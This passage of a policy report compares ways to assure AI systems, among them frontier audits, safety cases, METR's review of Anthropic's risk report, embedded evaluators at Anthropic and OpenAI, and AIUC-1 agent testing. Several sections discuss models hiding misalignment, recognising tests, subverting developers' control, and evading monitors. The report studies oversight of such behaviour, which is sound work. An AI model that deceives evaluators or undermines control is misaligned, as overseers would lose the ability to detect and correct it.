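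The two facts do not establish that poor audits led to the attack. A careful SOC 2 auditor would have asked how LiteLLM's developers chose outside components, who could publish a new version, and how they protected the keys for doing so, and might have found a weakness that the attackers later used. But the auditor would have examined only a sample of records, and a company with a sensible procedure for outside tools can still install one that attackers have secretly altered, as happens even at companies with thorough audits.

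An investigator would need to identify the control that failed, and show that a competent auditor would have noticed and the company would have fixed it in time, to establish that the certification mattered. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames trust in Delve for the exposure of 40,000 people's data at another company, Mercor, without taking these steps. The article also advertises a discount on a competitor's product.

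The LiteLLM case shows that a buyer could have seen a valid-looking certificate without being able to tell how much work went into the audit, and this would be true even if the attack had never happened.

### New York's bias audits

If the law is clear about who needs an audit, making it compulsory prevents companies from going without one. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to get a yearly bias audit of automated tools used to choose people for jobs or promotion. The auditor must be independent, but the employer or the tool's vendor still selects and pays the auditor. The employer must then publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

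The audit reports an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Hiring software that shortlisted 20% of older applicants and 30% of younger ones would have a ratio of 0.67, well below the 0.8 that American employment lawyers often use as a warning sign. The audits required by the law would not reveal this, because they cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age. The law also sets no minimum ratio.

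Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other considerations. An employer that treats a score as one factor among several can conclude that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot see how much weight its recruiters really give the score.

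For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may have broken the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided their tool was outside the law's scope. Outsiders can't tell which, so the researchers call the result "null compliance" rather than non-compliance.

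Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Perhaps most tools do produce ratios that high, but the published audits may also be a selective sample. An employer with a bad result has good reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not cover it. In either case the public may never see the audit, and even an honest auditor cannot prevent that.

The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls to the city's helpline about such tools, and three-quarters went to the wrong place. The 17 cases are not proven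 violations, but the size of the gap suggests that the department did not review the companies thoroughly.

### Comparing the remedies

Each of the main proposals changes a different part of the arrangement.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning auditors | The vendor cannot pick a lenient one | The auditor can still do very little work |
| Pooling fees | The vendor cannot withhold payment | The vendor still controls access to its systems |
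| Liability | A careless audit can become expensive | Victims must notice the harm and trace it to the audit |
| Insurance | The payer loses money if the audit is wrong | Harm that never leads to a claim |
| Supervision | A lenient auditor is more likely to be caught | The vendor still chooses and pays |

Assigning auditors to companies does the most to remove the reward for leniency, which may be why companies and auditors rarely accept it. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American lawmakers created an independent body to oversee the auditors of public companies. They did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the country's financial regulator testified in favour of doing so. Assignment also has a drawback in AI, where few auditors have the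 right skills. A random choice might send a specialist in medical software to examine a hiring tool, so the assigning body would have to choose from a list of firms competent in each field.

Pooled fees could come from a levy on developers, from a regulator or from large customers. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a much larger supply of AI auditors, but they recommend no particular payment model because there is little evidence on the alternatives. Pooling would not solve a problem specific to the leading AI developers, which is that their assessors also need access to unreleased models and a developer can refuse it next time. Brundage and colleagues warn that this may discourage unwelcome findings. Even an assessor funded entirely by charity can feel this pressure, so any pooled scheme would also need to give assessors a right of access.

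Liability appeals to people who dislike detailed regulation. Edelman suggests that a certifier which falls below a reasonable standard of care should be liable for its worst mistakes. At the time, TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certifications, which defeated the purpose of certifying. But it is hard to prove that a poor audit caused harm. LiteLLM's users would have to show that a better audit would have prevented the theft, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a tool was biased. Liability therefore suits large, visible losses, provided the law limits what small specialist firms could owe.

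Insurers have a direct interest in accurate audits, because they pay if an auditor they trusted was wrong. Brundage and colleagues see this as a reason to consider having insurers hire the auditors. This arrangement should work reasonably well for an AI agent that might pay false invoices, since the loss can be measured in money and the customer will claim for it. It would do little for wrongly rejected job applicants, who would seldom make a claim. Some insurers have also asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, so insurers may not be ready to take on this role.

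Supervision of auditors is the easiest remedy to add to existing regimes, because accreditation bodies already visit certifiers. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with power to withdraw accreditation and with standards that the government approves. Its value would depend on whether it repeated some of the auditors' work, as the Gujarat engineers did by taking their own readings. New York's city department, by contrast, supervised 32 companies and missed most of what the comptroller's staff noticed.

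For compulsory audits of systems with measurable errors, the best choice is probably the full set of Gujarat reforms, with assigned auditors, fees that cover the work and random repeat tests. This will cost more. The fee in Gujarat was nearly double what plants had been paying, though much of the money they paid before had not gone toward measurements.

For voluntary certificates, random repeat audits are a more realistic start. An accreditation body could have a second team redo one in twenty of each certifier's audits, then publish how often the two teams disagreed on a major finding. Buyers comparing two identical certificates would then have some reason to prefer the stricter certifier, and so would vendors that wanted their business.

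## Assurance arrangements built for AI

Random repeat audits would make lenient certifiers easier to spot, but even a strict certifier examines a management system, which may reveal little about how a model behaves. Since 2025, developers, researchers and insurers have been working on arrangements designed for AI. Four are developed enough to compare with the older regimes: audits of frontier developers, safety cases, assessors who work inside the developer, and certificates tied to repeated tests and insurance.

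### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose audits for frontier developers, whose general-purpose models are no more than a year behind the best. Auditors would use non-public information to check the company's safety and security claims. They would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as chatbot addiction.

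The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditors rely on | What they can speak to | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company tells them | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The best current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements | Risks across the company as well | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
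| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions than at AAL-2 | The full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough of their own checks to rule out serious deception by the company | The same, even if the company is trying to mislead them | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need deeper access at each higher assurance level. Depending on the audit, they might examine a model's internals, training processes, records of decisions and how the company allocates its computing power, and interview staff. If a company gives auditors a list of five models but leaves out a sixth, auditors who work from the list may report accurately on all five and miss the other. If they can also see how the company uses its computing power, they might notice that a third of it goes to an undisclosed project. To rule out deception, they would also need to know that the records of computing use are genuine,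 which partly explains why AAL-4 is not yet achievable.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the organisation because testing one part can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole, which they call an abstraction error. Risk depends on how models, hardware and company decisions interact, and a model can do harm before any customer uses it, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor also looks at the organisation, but mostly checks whether it follows its own procedures. A frontier auditor would test the systems too, and could choose the measures and criteria instead of accepting the company's.

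To deal with out-of-date results, each conclusion would lapse automatically when an important condition behind it fails. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance at intervals, review major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes between reviews.

The proposal does little to solve the shortage of people with the necessary skills or to settle who should pay. The levels could also mislead buyers in the same way as the phrase "certified AI chatbot". AAL-2 describes how thorough an audit was, so a developer could receive a very bad AAL-2 report and still advertise the level.

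The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, all of which could gain work from a larger market for assessments. The recommendations therefore deserve a close look, though it would be hard to write a competent proposal without people who do this work.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers developed the method for installations such as nuclear plants and oil platforms, where each site has its own dangers and a standard checklist would miss some of them. The operator makes a claim, explains why it follows from simpler claims, and supplies evidence for each simpler claim.

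In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve.

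According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company now runs frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A model must also pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

These measures could support a simple safety case. Its claim might be that a model in training will not damage anyone else's computers. The argument would be that the model has no internet connection and that, if it finds one, OpenAI will notice and stop it before it does much harm. As evidence, OpenAI could supply the network settings, the results of its attempts to break the containment, and timed drills of the stop system.

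A written argument lets an assessor see the argument's weak points, whereas a checklist would show only that OpenAI has an emergency stop. The 35 seconds begin when someone orders the stop, so they exclude the time taken to detect a breach. If 1,200 agents each send one request a second, they can send 42,000 requests in 35 seconds, and many more if nobody notices them for an hour. The assessor should therefore ask for evidence of how quickly OpenAI detects a breach.

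The main weakness of a safety case is that it is normally written by the developer, who already believes the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official inquiry found that many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. AI developers may make the same mistake if their earlier models have caused no disaster.

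### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is close to a safety case. It divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit any damage.

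The claim that pervasive, severe misalignment is very unlikely rests on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic says each line alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several pieces of moderate evidence can support a strong conclusion only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason.

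Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence halves the odds. Four independent lines lower the chance to about 1.5%. If all four assume that models behave normally during tests, together they may lower it little more than a single line would, to about 11%. In the report's list of limitations, Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

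The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. A model may well find errors in a long document, but its approval is poor evidence that Claude models aren't hiding something.

METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

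These judgements are consistent. A shopkeeper who leaves the door unlocked may be right that nobody will rob the shop tonight if snow has closed the road. But that conclusion depends on the snow, not the lock, and will stop being correct when the snow melts.

Suppose a catastrophe can happen only if a model is misaligned, its safeguards fail, and it is capable enough to cause the catastrophe, and suppose these three conditions are independent. An assessor with no good evidence about alignment or safeguards might give misalignment and safeguard failure a 50% chance each. If there is a 1% chance that the model is capable enough, the overall risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25%. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to 12.5%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse.

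A model's limited capability is therefore a good reason for confidence about that model but not about its successors, and Anthropic's models are improving quickly. METR later estimated that their scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

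METR reached a similar verdict on another part of the August report, about AI that speeds up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A buyer told only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss the most useful part of both reviews.

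Jurkovic and colleagues describe their misalignment review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion but could not check much of the evidence itself. Anthropic could also veto publication. To its credit, it let a critical review appear without redactions, but when a company has a veto, readers cannot know whether a harsher review went unpublished.

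### Assessors inside the company

An assessor who works inside the company can check the evidence directly. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because a model may do harm while the developer is still training it or using it internally. Much of the risk also depends on factors these tests do not cover, such as whether monitors run on every internal use of the model.

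On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. The company therefore wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It compares the arrangement to placing examiners permanently inside the largest banks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

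A month later OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests or internal use reveal such behaviour, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
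- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, on the quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- Goodfire will analyse the inside of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

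In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Goodfire's work looks much like a contractor's. He welcomes the four agreements but argues that they fall short of the promise OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. The terms support his argument, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

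The comparison with banks is useful because American law sets out what bank examiners can do. The table uses those who supervise national banks.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors | Bank examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed models, records and staff; Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides | A legal right to examine all the bank's affairs and question people under oath |
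| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in set categories, such as customers' data and model designs | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information | The bank cannot edit the findings, but the detailed report stays secret |
| Delay | Anthropic cannot block publication | OpenAI can ask for a delay | The question seldom arises, because the public never sees the detailed report |
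| Payment | None for METR's autumn assessment, apart from free use of models | None to Transluce, though OpenAI covers its computing costs | Compulsory fees from banks to the regulator |
| Legal powers | None | None | Orders to stop a practice, fines, and removal of managers |

METR has an advantage over bank examiners because it has the right to publish its findings, while a bank's customers cannot read what examiners found. But examiners can order a bank to change, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic could end METR's access, and METR could then do little except say so publicly. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, considers this weakness decisive and concludes that METR is not a meaningful check.

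Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings from its supervisors, who had noticed many of its problems but had not forced it to fix them in time. An examiner with METR's freedom to publish might have alarmed depositors sooner, which is one reason regulators keep such findings secret. Publishing findings about an AI model would not start a bank run, so the case for secrecy is weaker in AI, except where details would help attackers.

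Gyges also objects that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw. But few people understand frontier models, and many of them know one another. Excluding everyone with friends at a developer would leave very few competent assessors, so it seems more practical to require disclosure, limit the closest relationships and impose a waiting period on moves between assessors and developers.

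The objection about size is harder to answer. METR's first long assessment inside Anthropic lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. The assessors held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. That is far more than the five days an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might spend examining a small company, but regulators keep dozens of examiners at each of the largest banks.

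According to Bot Mutiny, METR reported that Anthropic's redactions to this assessment removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. In the review published alongside the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader category than those it announced in October. If Anthropic applies the narrower categories to METR's next assessment, readers should see more of the evidence.

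When an assessment omits its evidence, readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a particular problem for AI because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model would undermine human control. An accountant who keeps a client's invoices secret can still tell readers which rules they applied, but an AI assessor often has no such rules to cite. Keeping the evidence secret also prevents other researchers from learning from the assessor's reasoning.

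OpenAI's terms limit publication in other ways. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the Hugging Face intrusion happened in an internal research environment. The complete report, including those results, will still go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

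Both assessors can at least describe these limits and explain how they affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. A SOC 2 report contains nothing quite like this, and adding it would be an easy way to improve most of the older regimes. A buyer who knew that an assessor had asked for the training data and not received it could take that into account when judging the conclusions.

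Embedded assessors and safety cases work best together. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state its safety claims and the assessors try to confirm or refute them. The developer then has to commit to claims that could turn out to be false, and the assessors know what to look for. The assessors would still need freedom to investigate dangers that no claim mentions, or the developer could avoid an awkward finding by leaving out the relevant claim.

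### AIUC-1: repeated tests and insurance

None of the arrangements described so far would help much with the shop's refund agent, because it is too small a product to justify six people in an office. AIUC-1 is a certification for AI agents like it. Its creator, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, also arranges insurance for such agents.

To get the AIUC-1 certificate, a vendor must show that it has suitable controls and let outside testers attack the agent with hostile messages. The testers look for harmful answers, invented facts, leaked data and improper use of tools. The certificate lasts a year, and the tests must be repeated at least every three months. The testers therefore examine the product, as a smart-contract auditor does, and return more often than an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier.

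Three months is still a long time between tests of an AI product, because the shop's supplier could change its model the day after a test. At 3,000 refunds a day, the agent would then handle about 270,000 refunds before the next test. Retesting after every important change, and at least quarterly, would fit the risk better.

How much the insurance adds depends on who bears the loss. Suppose the shop has a policy that pays up to $5 million after the shop has paid the first $100,000, and the agent causes a loss of $8 million. The insurer pays $5 million and the shop bears the other $3 million. An insurer that expects to pay that much will want strict tests before it sets the price. This incentive is weaker if the company that writes the standard only sells the policies and passes the losses to other insurers, because it earns more from every certificate and loses little from a bad one.

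The policy also has to cover the loss in question. It might cover false refunds but not fines, or it might pay the shop but not a customer whose address the agent revealed, who would then have to sue for compensation.

There seems to be no public record of how often certified agents fail their quarterly tests, or of whether they cause fewer losses than other agents. Insurers will learn something about this from claims, but slowly. If an insurer covers 100 agents and each has a 1% chance of a large loss in a year, there is about a 37% chance of a year with no large loss. If the risk were half as high, that chance would be about 61%, so one year without a large loss is weak evidence of the true risk. Until insurers have claims data from many more agents and years, they will base their prices largely on the same tests that the certificate uses.

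### The objection that they are voluntary and new

All these arrangements currently depend on companies agreeing to take part. A developer can decline an audit, publish a thin safety case or let an assessor's agreement expire, and the developer with the most to hide has the most reason to do so. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits*, which retells a Reuters investigation from October 2026, describes negotiations in which both companies sought to restrict what evaluators could publish.

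The arrangements are also too new for anyone to know whether they reduce harm. Evidence of that kind took many years to appear for ISO 9001.

Developers reply that voluntary arrangements can start before lawmakers have agreed on what to require. The European standards for high-risk AI are late even though the law that needs them is already in place. A developer can also quickly change terms that turn out badly, whereas a regulator would struggle to rewrite its rules as fast. Jurkovic and colleagues had only a document to work from and were subject to a veto. Five days before their review appeared, Anthropic announced much deeper access with no veto.

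Not all the companies present voluntary assessment as a substitute for law. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do. It also supports two related California bills, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. In the meantime, it plans to develop voluntary standards with other frontier developers. Supporting the bills places little burden on OpenAI until they pass, but makes it harder for the company to argue later that outside assessment is unnecessary.

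The developers have a good case for starting now, because assessors are learning what access they need, which redactions hide too much and how long the work takes. Lawmakers could hardly write sensible rules without that experience. The case for leaving the arrangements as they are is much weaker, because a developer can currently withdraw the terms that matter most, especially access and the right to publish. Once lawmakers have enough experience to draw on, they could guarantee those terms without prescribing the methods of assessment, which are likely to keep changing.

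The table compares the four arrangements on the points where the older regimes had most trouble with AI.

| Arrangement | Object | Evidence | Validity | Competence | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI audit | Models, hardware and the organisation together | Non-public information, though the two deepest levels are not yet feasible | Conclusions lapse when their conditions fail | Needs many more skilled auditors than exist | No agreed way to pay; the developer controls access |
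| Safety case | A stated claim about a stated use | Tied to each step of the argument, but often thin | Until an assumption fails, if somebody notices | Reviewers must understand both the model and the argument | The developer writes its own case |
| Embedded assessor | Training, internal use and procedures | Internal records and interviews, of which the public sees only part | Weeks or months of work, with no guaranteed return | Strong technical skills, but very few people | Often no fee, but the developer can end the arrangement |
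| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it | Repeated attacks and tests | One year, with new tests every three months | Specialist testers work alongside auditors | The vendor still pays, but an insurer may lose money |
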